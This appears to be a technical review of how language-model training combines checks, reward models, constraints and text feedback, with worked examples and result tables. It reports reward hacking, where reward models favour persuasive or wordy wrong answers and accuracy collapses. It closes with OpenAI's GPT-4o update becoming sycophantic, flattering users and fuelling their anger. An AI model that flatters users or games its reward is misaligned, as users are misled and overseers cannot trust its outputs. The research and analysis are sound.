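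Predictions like this were fairly accurate for the best sequence, but for other sequences they missed how training changes the randomness of the model's word choice. Training on coding and mathematics made word choice less random on every task, while training on writing made it more random. When the starting model was trained on general questions with a higher randomness setting, it scored only 13.9 on them, compared with 51.4 at the normal setting. This is another reason to train on writing last.

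The same kind of measurement would have given Lanchantin and colleagues a reason not to end with the reward model, because training on it alone lowered the MATH500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. In Omni-Thinker, training on writing alone left the mathematics score at 56.0, slightly above its starting score. Whether it is safe to train on preferences last therefore depends on how that training affects earlier skills. Li and colleagues used test scores to choose their sequence, so their comparison with mixed training may slightly favor the sequence.

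### Routing when most questions have answers

In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) present HARMO, a method for training models that answer questions about images. If the answer to a question can be checked, a rule supplies the reward; otherwise, a reward model does. Gulhane and Indurthi compared this routing with using a reward model for every question.

| Reward used in training | Average of three mathematics tests |
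|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.3 |
| Reward model for every question | 42.3 |
| Rules where possible, text similarity elsewhere | 43.8 |
| Rules where possible, reward model elsewhere | 45.1 |

Routing nearly doubled the average gain in mathematics on a 3-billion-parameter model. Gulhane and Indurthi found that the reward model tended to prefer wordy explanations to correct ones. The last row may overstate the benefit, because its scores are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for a version that also rewarded correct formatting. Without that extra reward, the average was 44.4.

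About three-quarters of the 21,192 training questions had checkable answers, so routing changed the reward for most of them. For the remaining questions, replacing a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a simple measure of similarity to a reference answer lowered the mathematics average by only about a point. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence for using checks wherever they exist. It shows little about how much the reward model improved open-ended answers, because most of the tests had definite answers.

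HARMO also applies several rewards to the same answer, adding the format reward and a length penalty to the accuracy reward. The penalty applies to wrong answers that are shorter than the shortest correct answer in the group. The researchers added it because their models had begun writing short, incomplete answers, the opposite of what happened with Lanchantin and colleagues' reward model. The penalty raised the mathematics average to 45.5, although the score on one of the three tests fell.

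### Turning comments into yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to give human feedback some of the precision of a checkable reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (RLBFF), starts from written comments because comparisons don't record why a person preferred one answer. For the train problem, someone might write "The explanation is easy to follow, but the time is wrong." A language model turns this comment into two judgements, "clarity: yes" and "accuracy: no".

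The comments came from more than 7,000 people who had reviewed pairs of answers to about 40,000 prompts, with up to three people commenting on each answer. The language model had to quote the words that supported each judgement. The researchers discarded judgements of "partially" and kept a principle only when all the reviewers of an answer had raised something similar. This reduced 1.2 million judgements to about 100,000. Three volunteers then checked a sample of 126, and the majority agreed with 88.9% of the judgements. However, the volunteers often disagreed with one another, even though the questions were yes-or-no.

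The researchers trained a reward model to output "yes" or "no" when given a prompt, an answer and a principle. The reward is the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no".

On JudgeBench, which tests how well models recognise the better of two answers, this reward model scored 76.3, compared with 68.9 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers. For the higher score, the researchers chose a suitable principle for each category of question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the score fell to 70.9, so most of the advantage came from matching the principle to the category.

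They then used the method to train the language model Qwen3-32B. A reward model that reasons before scoring rated each answer against a principle taken from the comments, which Qwen3-32B was not given.

| Training | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 67.6 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 47.5 | 67.4 |
| RLBFF | 55.6 | 70.3 |

The Bradley–Terry model gave its score without reasoning first, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of explicit principles from that of a more capable judge. RLBFF also doesn't make a human judgement as reliable as a calculation, because "Accuracy: no" is still a model's prediction of what a reviewer would conclude.

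### Separate experts and model judges

For its next major model generation, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced the previous model's stage of reinforcement learning on mixed rewards with imitation of expert models. The company first trained separate experts for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own rewards. It then trained one final model to imitate more than ten of them.

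The final model writes its own answers and learns to match the experts' probabilities for each token. Training minimises

w₁ × KL(final model, expert 1) + w₂ × KL(final model, expert 2) + …

where the weights w reflect each expert's importance. This is the same measure of distance as in the drift penalty, but here it pulls the model toward the experts instead of holding it near its starting point. The train problem would mainly teach the final model to imitate the mathematics expert. The final model would never have to weigh a check against a reward model's score. DeepSeek presents this as a way to avoid the losses that often come with mixed reinforcement learning, but the quality of each expert still depends on the reward that trained it.

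For tasks that a program can easily verify, DeepSeek used rules and tests. For the rest, it replaced the conventional reward model, which needs many human annotations, with the language model itself, which judged answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Reinforcement learning trained the model both to answer and to judge. *DeepSeek-V4* reports better performance with only a "minimal set" of human annotations.

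These methods already relied on few direct human judgements. Omni-Thinker used a language model to compare pairs of creative writing answers, so the researchers didn't have to collect human preferences for that purpose. HARMO's reward model is of a type that learns from both synthetic and human feedback. In RLBFF, people wrote the comments, but a language model identified the principles they expressed.

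A model judge costs less than a panel of reviewers and can apply a rubric to millions of answers. But it may share the weaknesses of the model it is grading, especially when the two are the same network. If DeepSeek's model has wrongly learned that a drug is safe for children, it could give that advice and then grade it as accurate. A reliable database or a person who knew the drug could supply the correction, but a rubric that only required accuracy would not contain it.

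## How can several scores be turned into one training signal?

When a check and a reward model both score an answer, the designer needs a rule for combining the scores. Simply adding them can favour a wrong answer, as in the train problem. To compare rules on a simpler example, suppose a correct answer gets 1 from the check and 1 from the reward model, while a wrong but persuasive answer gets 0 and 4. The sums are 2 and 4, so adding the scores favours the wrong answer.

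### Weights and scale

The check can change the total by only 1 point, whereas a reward model's scores have no fixed range. Designers usually correct for this with weights:

total = w₁ × check + w₂ × reward model's score

Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the correct answer 1.0 and the wrong one 0.4. But these weights fail on any prompt where the reward model scores the wrong answer more than 9 points above the correct one. A much smaller weight for the reward model would work on more prompts, but the difference between its scores for two correct answers would then have little effect.

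Rescaling the reward model's scores also helps. If the program maps the range from −5 to 5 onto 0 to 1, the scores of 1 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.9, and the totals are 1.6 and 0.9. If it instead rescales each prompt's scores separately, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, both answers total 1. A fixed range avoids that tie, but it has to fit the scores of answers the model hasn't written yet. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, warns that a score that varies widely can dominate the total even when the others have substantial weights.

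Whatever the weights, enough points on one score can make up for failure on another. Weights also have little effect when one goal is much easier than the other. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewarded small versions of DeepSeek's R1 for correct mathematics and for keeping answers within 4,000 tokens. One model earned nearly the full reward for length within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell. With another model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard mathematics test by at most 1.3 percentage points each time. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

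### Adding judgements of single steps

A weighted sum can work well when both scores concern the same goal. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, use one for tasks with many steps, such as operating a computer or finding objects in a text-based game. Each step's reward is

O + (λ / m) × (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₘ)

Here O is 1 if the whole attempt succeeds and −1 if it fails. A language model judges the step m times (three in these experiments), and each judgement S is 1 for progress or −1 for a mistake or no progress. With λ at 1, a step that two of the three judgements approve gets 1.33 in a successful attempt and −0.67 in a failed one, and even unanimous judgements can only cancel the outcome. With λ at 4, the judgements can outweigh the outcome. The same step would get 0.33 in a failed attempt, and a step with only one approval would get −0.33 in a successful attempt.

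The researchers varied only λ in the text game. The agent's success rate was 48.0% with λ at 1/4, 54.1% at 1 and 53.3% at 4. Letting the judgements outweigh the outcome did little harm, probably because the system also trains the judge to agree with the outcome. The judgements then mostly show which steps helped, whereas a reward model that gives persuasive errors high scores rewards a different result.

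### Bounding the reward model's score

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, let the reward model rank answers only against others with the same result on the check. Their method, HERO, divides the answers to a prompt into those that failed and those that passed, then gives each answer

−α + 2α × position, if it failed
(1 − β) + 2β × position, if it passed

The position runs from 0 for the group's lowest reward-model score to 1 for its highest. With α and β at 0.05, failed answers get between −0.05 and 0.05, and passed answers get between 0.95 and 1.05. In the example, each answer is alone in its group and has position 0, so the correct one gets 0.95 and the wrong one gets −0.05. The wrong answer would still get −0.05 if its reward-model score were 400. As long as α and β add up to less than 1, every passed answer ranks above every failed one.

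The researchers had reason to restrict the reward model. When they trained with it alone on problems whose answers are hard to check, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, but accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from about 75% to almost zero.

The researchers also compared HERO with weighted sums. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on four problem sets with easily checked answers and on HardVerify-Math, whose answers are harder to check.

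| Reward | Average of four easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Check only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Best of three weighted sums | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| HERO without prompt weighting | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best weighted sum was hardly better than the check alone. Most of HERO's gain came from bounding the scores, and the rest came from giving more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores varied widely. HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems and the model answered each once, so chance could shift a score by about 3 points. On a second model, HERO did better than the check alone on the easily checked tests but worse on HardVerify-Math (28.4 against 31.6).

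HERO is vulnerable to checks that reject correct answers. Tao and colleagues tried three automatic checks on a sample of hard-to-check problems. The best rejected 32% of correct answers, and the strictest rejected 90%. HERO can move a wrongly rejected answer to the top of the failed group, but that answer still scores at least 0.9 below every passed answer. Wider score ranges, with α at 0.1 or 0.2, worked better when the training problems included hard-to-check ones.

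### Requiring a good score on every count

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed an earlier way to stop one high score from hiding a low one. The designer chooses a reference value for each score, representing an answer that is good enough, and the total is

ln σ(score₁ − reference₁) + ln σ(score₂ − reference₂)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so each σ is the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. The total is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on both counts, provided the two judgements are independent. Well above the reference, an extra point adds almost nothing. Well below it, each lost point costs almost a full point.

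With both references at 0, the correct answer gets −0.63 and the wrong one −0.71, so the correct one narrowly wins. With the references halfway between the two answers' scores, at 0.5 for the check and 2.5 for the reward model, the correct answer gets −2.18 and the wrong one −1.18, so the wrong one wins. The choice of references therefore matters as much as the choice of weights did.

The problem arises partly because a check's 0 and 1 are not Bradley–Terry scores. With a reference of 0, the formula gives a failed answer a 50% chance of being good. A designer could instead enter the probability that an answer is correct given the check's result. If that probability is 99% for a passed answer and 1% for a failed one, and the reward model's reference is 2.5, the totals become −1.71 for the passed answer and −4.81 for the failed one.

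Wang and colleagues combined two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They compared their rule with the best of several weighted sums, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Their rule produced more answers that beat the starting model's median on both counts, however far training had moved the language model from its starting point. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences, so any flaws in that data could affect it too. In a separate test on helpfulness, using a reference of 0 for every prompt gave worse results than the untransformed score. Comparisons don't fix a reward's absolute level, so 0 can represent a good answer to one prompt and a bad answer to another.

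### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced a method in which the designer states how much failure is acceptable and the program finds the weight. They asked people to compare answers separately for helpfulness and for harm, and to label each answer safe or unsafe. A reward model learned helpfulness, and a cost model learned to give harmful answers positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. Training then maximises the average reward while keeping

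average cost + d ≤ 0

where a higher d makes the limit stricter. To do this, the program scores each answer as

reward − λ × cost

and adjusts the multiplier λ during training. It raises λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under.

To apply this to the two answers, let the reward be the reward model's score and the cost be 1 for failing the check and −1 for passing. The correct answer gets 1 + λ and the wrong one 4 − λ, so the correct one wins once λ exceeds 1.5. Suppose the designer allows 10% of answers to fail, which makes d equal to 0.8. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also handle images, gives the update as

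new ln λ = old ln λ + α × λ × (average cost + d)

If λ starts at 1, α is 0.1 and half the answers keep failing, λ reaches 1.62 after five updates. The correct answer then gets a score of 2.62 and the wrong one gets 2.38.

Dai and colleagues compared their method with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more, and of 0.5 or less, improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but GPT-4 still judged their results worse than those of the adjustable multiplier. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.1% to 2.45%, though each round also used new human judgements and, from the second, new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also made the human feedback more consistent. Annotators agreed 69% of the time about helpfulness and 67% about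 safety, but only 62% when they gave one overall preference.

The limit applies only to the average, so many very safe answers can offset a dangerous one. Later methods address this and other weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

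### No credit without a pass

A gate counts the second score only if the first reaches a threshold:

total = check + reward model's score, if the answer passes
total = 0, if it fails

The correct answer gets 2 and the wrong one gets 0. This works only if the reward model's scores can't fall too low, because a correct answer with a reward-model score of −3 would total −2 and rank below every wrong answer. A gate also gives all wrong answers the same total, so the model learns nothing from a prompt on which every answer is wrong, whereas HERO would still rank those answers.

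Liu and colleagues fixed the problem with easy goals by using a gate that gave the length bonus only to correct answers. Their model no longer gained by writing short wrong answers, and early in training its accuracy dipped only slightly.

### What is lost when a program normalises the sum

Whatever the rule, the training algorithm may change the scores again before using them. The full version of GRPO divides each answer's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the totals vary:

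advantage = (total − group average) / group standard deviation

If two answers have totals of 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. Totals of 0 and 2 have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.414, which gives the same advantages. The model therefore learns as much from an answer that meets one goal as from one that meets both. With only two answers, any two different totals produce these same advantages, however large the difference.

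This division can also undo part of HERO's design. If both answers to a prompt fail, their scores of −0.05 and 0.05 become −0.707 and 0.707, so the reward model has as much influence on that prompt as the check has on others. The division also cancels any extra weight given to a whole prompt, so HERO's prompt weighting can help only if training omits the division.

Gulhane and Indurthi left the division out of HARMO because it can give some prompts too much influence. Totals of 0 and 1 then yield advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, while totals of 0 and 2 yield −1 and 1. Liu and colleagues instead normalise each score separately and then add:

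combined advantage = w₁ × normalised check + w₂ × normalised second score

When the GDPO method compares two answers on two goals, an answer that beats the other on one goal gets a combined advantage of 0.707, and an answer that beats it on both gets 1.414. GDPO then normalises the combined advantages across all the prompts in a training batch, so that adding more scores doesn't make the updates larger.

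Normalising each score separately puts them on the same scale, but the check and the reward model still rank the two example answers in opposite orders. The correct answer gets 0.707 from the check and −0.707 from the reward model, and the wrong answer gets the reverse, so with equal weights both total 0. If the check has the larger weight, the correct answer gets the higher total, however far apart the reward model's original scores are. The drawback is that a reward-model lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 3.

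In tests of software tool use, Liu and colleagues rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for correct calls and for correct format. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Leaving out the division therefore isn't always safe. In the mathematics experiments, GDPO gave higher accuracy than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons across three models and five tests, and fewer overlong answers in all 15. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, all three models were less accurate after training with either method than before. The researchers also tried the gate on the 7-billion-parameter model.

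| Training | AIME accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the gate ended above the starting accuracy, and its gain of 2.3 points is less than one problem on a 30-problem test. Adding the gate to GRPO helped about as much as replacing GRPO with GDPO, but it led to many more overlong answers. A coding experiment added a third reward, for code that runs without errors. GDPO and GRPO passed similar shares of the tests in that experiment, but GDPO's code had fewer errors and its answers exceeded the length limit less often.

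Other developers soon adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a model that rewrites prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent.

### Choosing between the rules

The rules give different results for the same two answers because they are based on different assumptions about how much of a gain in one score makes up for a loss in the other.

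| Rule | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Assumption about the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2 | 4 | A point on either score is worth the same |
| Bounding, α = β = 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 | No reward-model score makes up for a failed check |
| Log-sigmoids, references at 0 | −0.63 | −0.71 | Falling short on one score costs more than excelling on the other earns |
| Constraint, λ = 1.62 | 2.62 | 2.38 | Some failures are acceptable, up to a stated average |
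| Gate | 2 | 0 | Quality is worth nothing in an answer that fails |
| GDPO, equal weights | 0 | 0 | A typical difference on one score is worth a typical difference on the other |

Bounding and gating work well when the check is reliable. If the "wrong" answer were actually correct and the check had rejected it for its format, both rules would have misranked the two answers, while the plain sum would have ranked them correctly. A constraint makes more sense when a designer can say what failure rate is tolerable but not how many points of helpfulness a failure is worth.

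Bounding, log-sigmoids and the adjustable multiplier each outperformed weighted sums in tests that used the same starting model and scores. GDPO and the gate each outperformed an equally weighted sum trained with GRPO. These results can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests used different tasks and combined different kinds of score. Wang and colleagues and Dai and colleagues combined two models of human judgement, while Liu and colleagues combined only automatic checks. Tao and colleagues combined a check with a reward model, but that model had learned to score mathematics from answers a program could verify rather than from people's preferences. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about rewards for tone or clarity, where a high score may be unrelated to correctness.

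## Can feedback in words or hints replace some of the rewards?

Suppose a language model writes a function in the programming language Python that averages a list of numbers. The function divides their sum by how many there are, so it crashes when a test gives it an empty list. Three signals could follow:

| Signal | Content | What it tells the model |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | The attempt failed |
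| Error message from Python | "Division by zero", with the line and the input | Where it failed, and on what |
| Comment from a reviewer | "Return 0 when the list is empty" | What to write instead |

A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information, and only 0.47 bits on average if the model fails nine times in ten. Feedback that names the faulty line in a 20-line program gives 4.3 bits if every line is equally likely to be wrong.

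The score is least useful when the model almost always fails, because GRPO learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt scores 0. With eight attempts, this happens 43% of the time if the model succeeds on average once in ten attempts, and 92% of the time if it succeeds once in a hundred. A comment can still help, but only if the training program can turn words into changes in the policy.

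### Hints that steer actions

One way is to convert advice into action probabilities. Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, did this for Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road. They used 1,935 explanations that online workers had written about which move to make and why. One network learned to write advice for the current screen, and another learned to score each action from the screen and the advice. The program then calculates

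combined score = α × advice score + (1 − α) × score learned from reward

and converts the results into probabilities. Suppose the advice scores moving forward at 2 and waiting at 0, while experience scores them at 0 and 1. With α at 0.6, the probability of moving forward is 0.69. With α at 0.2, it is 0.40. The weight fell during training, and the last 4,500 of 10,500 episodes used only what the agent had learned from reward.

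With frequent rewards, the advised agent soon found a decent policy, while an agent without advice struggled to reach the goal for 3,000 episodes. When the only rewards or penalties came from reaching the goal or dying, the unadvised agent learned to stand still. Tasrin and colleagues report that advice helped here too. They compared it only with no advice, so the results don't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the moves the workers recommended.

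A hint can also be a direction, such as "more to the left". *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc et al., 2025) tests a method that uses such hints on simulated billiards, where the agent chooses the direction of each shot. A trainer first labels random shots with hints, and a network learns to predict the hint for any shot as a small turn. When the agent later proposes a shot, the network turns it, checks the new direction and turns it again if necessary. With turns of 5°, a shot at 30° that should be at 40° would go to 35° and then to 40°.

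The agent uses these corrections in every other episode and learns from the task reward how each corrected shot turned out. The corrections stop after a set number of episodes.

| Task | Hints needed | Good-or-bad judgements needed | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billiards | 500 to 1,000 | About five times as many | About as many |
| Walking robot, reward only for reaching the goal or colliding | 350 to 500 | Almost ten times as many | 50 to 100 |

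The hints cut training time in billiards by about a third. In the walking task, the agent learned almost nothing without guidance.

One reason for the saving is that most random shots are bad. The judge approved shots within 5° of the right direction, which is about 3% of random shots, so each judgement carried only about 0.18 bits on average. "Left" or "right" carries about one bit, which roughly matches the fivefold saving. In the walking task, the judge approved anything within 20°, and the same calculation predicts only a twofold saving, so the number of bits doesn't fully explain the result. A hint also shows the agent which way to change its action, while repeated "bad" judgements leave it to find a good action by itself.

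Programs with access to a good direction supplied the labels for these comparisons. In a final test, the researchers gave 500 hints themselves in under 40 minutes. The resulting policy guided a real robot around obstacles with few collisions.

Hints worked less well for large changes. When Schiavi and colleagues moved a trained robot to a very different simulated building, it succeeded in 68% of its attempts. Corrections learned from hints lowered the success rate to 65% when they could turn the robot by up to 60°, and to 61% when they could turn it in any direction. A program that knew the layout and could also turn the robot in any direction raised the rate to 93%, so the problem was in the learned corrections.

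### Learning to answer as if the comment were there

A language model can often fix its program after reading an error message, but users want a working program the first time. Self-distillation trains the model to answer from the question alone as it would answer with the message in view. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, describe a version called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which works as follows:

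1. The model writes a program from the question alone.
2. A second program tests it and returns any error messages or failed tests.
3. The same model reads the question and the message, then calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its original program.
4. Training changes the probability of each token according to

token's advantage = ln(probability with the message / probability without it)

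In the averaging function, suppose the message lowers the probability of starting with "return" from 0.9 to 0.2. It also raises the probability of starting with "if", which could begin a check for an empty list, from 0.05 to 0.7. The advantage is then −1.50 for "return" and 2.64 for "if". The tokens that add up the numbers keep almost the same probabilities, so their advantages are close to zero. GRPO would give every token in the failed program the same negative advantage.

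A program writes the feedback in SDPO, but the method still uses a score. If another attempt at the same problem passes the tests, SDPO shows the model that attempt along with the program's message.

On 131 programming-contest problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final accuracy. In a shorter run, error messages alone gave 39.9%, successful attempts alone gave 42.6%, and both together gave 48.3%. The messages were most useful when combined with attempts that had passed the tests.

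Hübotter and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of nine problems that it had rarely solved before training, even in 64 attempts. With up to 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs. Repeated sampling from the untrained model found one in 41.5%, and keeping past messages in the conversation without training found one in 35.6%. Feedback in words replaced rewards during the search, because the model was learning before it had received any, but tests were still needed to identify a correct solution.

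A model has to understand a message to learn from it. SDPO did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its results relative to GRPO generally improved with model size. Combining 90% of GRPO's advantage estimates with 10% of SDPO's gave better results for the smallest model in another family, but slightly hurt stronger models.

### Scoring the corrected answer

Other methods use the score to decide whether a comment led to a better answer. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had a 235-billion-parameter model write critiques for an 8-billion-parameter learner. The learner answers, reads the critique and answers again. Training then changes the probability of giving the second answer to the original question, without the critique, using

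advantage = reward of the second answer − average reward of the first answers

If two of eight first answers were right, their average reward is 0.25, so a correct second answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. If the average of the second answers were subtracted instead, every advantage would be zero when the critiques led to eight correct second answers.

The other method trains the learner to predict the critique while it learns from reward. The table shows scores for first answers, without a critique.

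| Task | Before training | Reward only (GRPO) | Learning from second answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing, out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were large on puzzles and small in mathematics. To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Learning from second answers then worked much less well, so the second try alone did not explain the benefit. However, the critic was about 30 times the size of the learner, so its critiques may have contained knowledge that a busy reviewer or an error message would not provide.

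The form of a comment also affects how well it works. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems. It averaged 19.7% with a pass-or-fail reward, 30.6% with self-distillation from a worked solution and 35.8% with self-distillation from a step-by-step critique. The worked solution used different wording and notation from the model's answer, so it lowered the probability of nearly every token, even in correct answers. The critique copied the correct steps word for word and changed only the wrong ones. A comment that said only "This step is correct" also lowered the probability of correct steps, because it did not repeat their wording.

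These figures come from only 30 test problems, and each is the best result from several saved versions of the model. The critic, a 32-billion-parameter model, was also given the worked solution.

### Scores and hints from the next message

In everyday use, a person's next message may both judge an agent's previous response and correct it. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a language model read each reply and score the previous response as 1, 0 or −1. If the reply contains a useful correction, the model also writes a short hint. "Thanks, looks good" yields only a score, while "you should have checked the file first" yields both. Training adds together a GRPO update based on the score and a self-distillation update based on the hint.

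Language models played the users in the main test. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows the average number of sessions before the model's first response satisfied a user three times in a row.

| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
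| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Stored notes, no training | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Adding hints to scores reduced the number of sessions needed, but hints alone took longer than scores alone. With a separate model for each user, keeping notes about past conversations worked as well as training on both signals. In a test on a larger model, randomly chosen hints took 16.1 sessions, about the same as scores alone, while choosing hints that left the model's most likely next tokens mostly unchanged took about 12.5.

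In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) used SDPO to train models on real people's messages, without a score. The data were 14,000 logged conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. An 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3 to 51.9. A 4-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score rose from 37.9 to 46.1, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Words from real users can train a model without a reward, but the gains were mostly modest.

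### Did the words cause the improvement?

Later tests cast doubt on some of the gains from self-distillation. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) retested SDPO and a related method that uses worked solutions. The gains didn't consistently extend to unseen problems, and they attribute the gains largely to overfitting or to the transfer of reasoning habits the model already had. In the SDPO coding experiment, the model was trained and tested on the same 131 problems, with only some of the tests held back.

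*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) examines a common arrangement in which the model reasons at length only when acting as the teacher, not as the student. At three model sizes, students did better by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 percentage points when the teacher saw only the problem than when it also saw the solution. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the teacher's longer reasoning. Kara and Ersoy used the same arrangement, which may explain part of their method's lead over GRPO. It wouldn't explain why critiques beat worked solutions, since they tested both under this arrangement.

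Error messages don't always help either. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports that, in a test on code for graphics processors, SDPO scored 26.3% with feedback and 30.4% without it, although results varied widely between runs. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a message may show that an attempt failed but not which decision caused the failure. With one attempt per problem, and so no successful attempt to learn from, SDPO got worse. Asking the model to work out the cause of the failure first reversed this.

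The teacher may also have information the student has to find. In a search task, a teacher that has seen a successful search can act as if it already has the evidence, while the student still has to look for it. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) found that the informed teacher performed better but the student didn't reliably learn from it.

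### What the comparisons hold fixed

Whether words save effort depends on what the researchers count.

| Test | Who supplied the words or hints | What the comparison measures or holds equal | Cost outside that measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CueLearner | Programs, then the researchers | Number of labels | Time per label |
| SDPO on code | A test program | Number of attempts | Rereading each attempt with the message |
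| Song and colleagues | A much larger model | Learner and tasks | Running the critic |
| Kara and Ersoy | A larger model that saw the solution | Text the learner generates | Running the critic |
| OpenClaw-RL | Models playing users | Sessions until success | Running the judge |

SDPO reduced the number of attempts fourfold, but each attempt still went through the tests. This is a real saving when the feedback is error messages, because the tests produce them anyway. If a person had to write each critique, the saving could disappear. For example, if a critique took two minutes and a good-or-bad judgement took five seconds, the critique would have to replace more than 24 judgements to save the person time. Schiavi and colleagues timed people giving hints, but in the language-model experiments in the table, programs or other models supplied the words.

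A wrong comment also affects these methods differently. Suppose the averaging function should report an error for an empty list, but the reviewer mistakenly wrote "return 0". Self-distillation from the comment alone would teach the model to return 0. Under Song and colleagues' method, the second answer would fail a test for empty lists, and training would make it less likely. Without such a test, the answer could pass, and the model would learn the mistake.

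No such test exists for friendliness or tone. In OpenClaw-RL, the same judge supplies the score and the hint, so if it misreads a sarcastic "great job", both signals can push the model in the wrong direction. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could deliberately steer a model toward unsafe behaviour over many conversations, since their method doesn't distinguish helpful corrections from manipulative ones.

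## When does a combined signal teach the wrong behaviour?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

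### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on user ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

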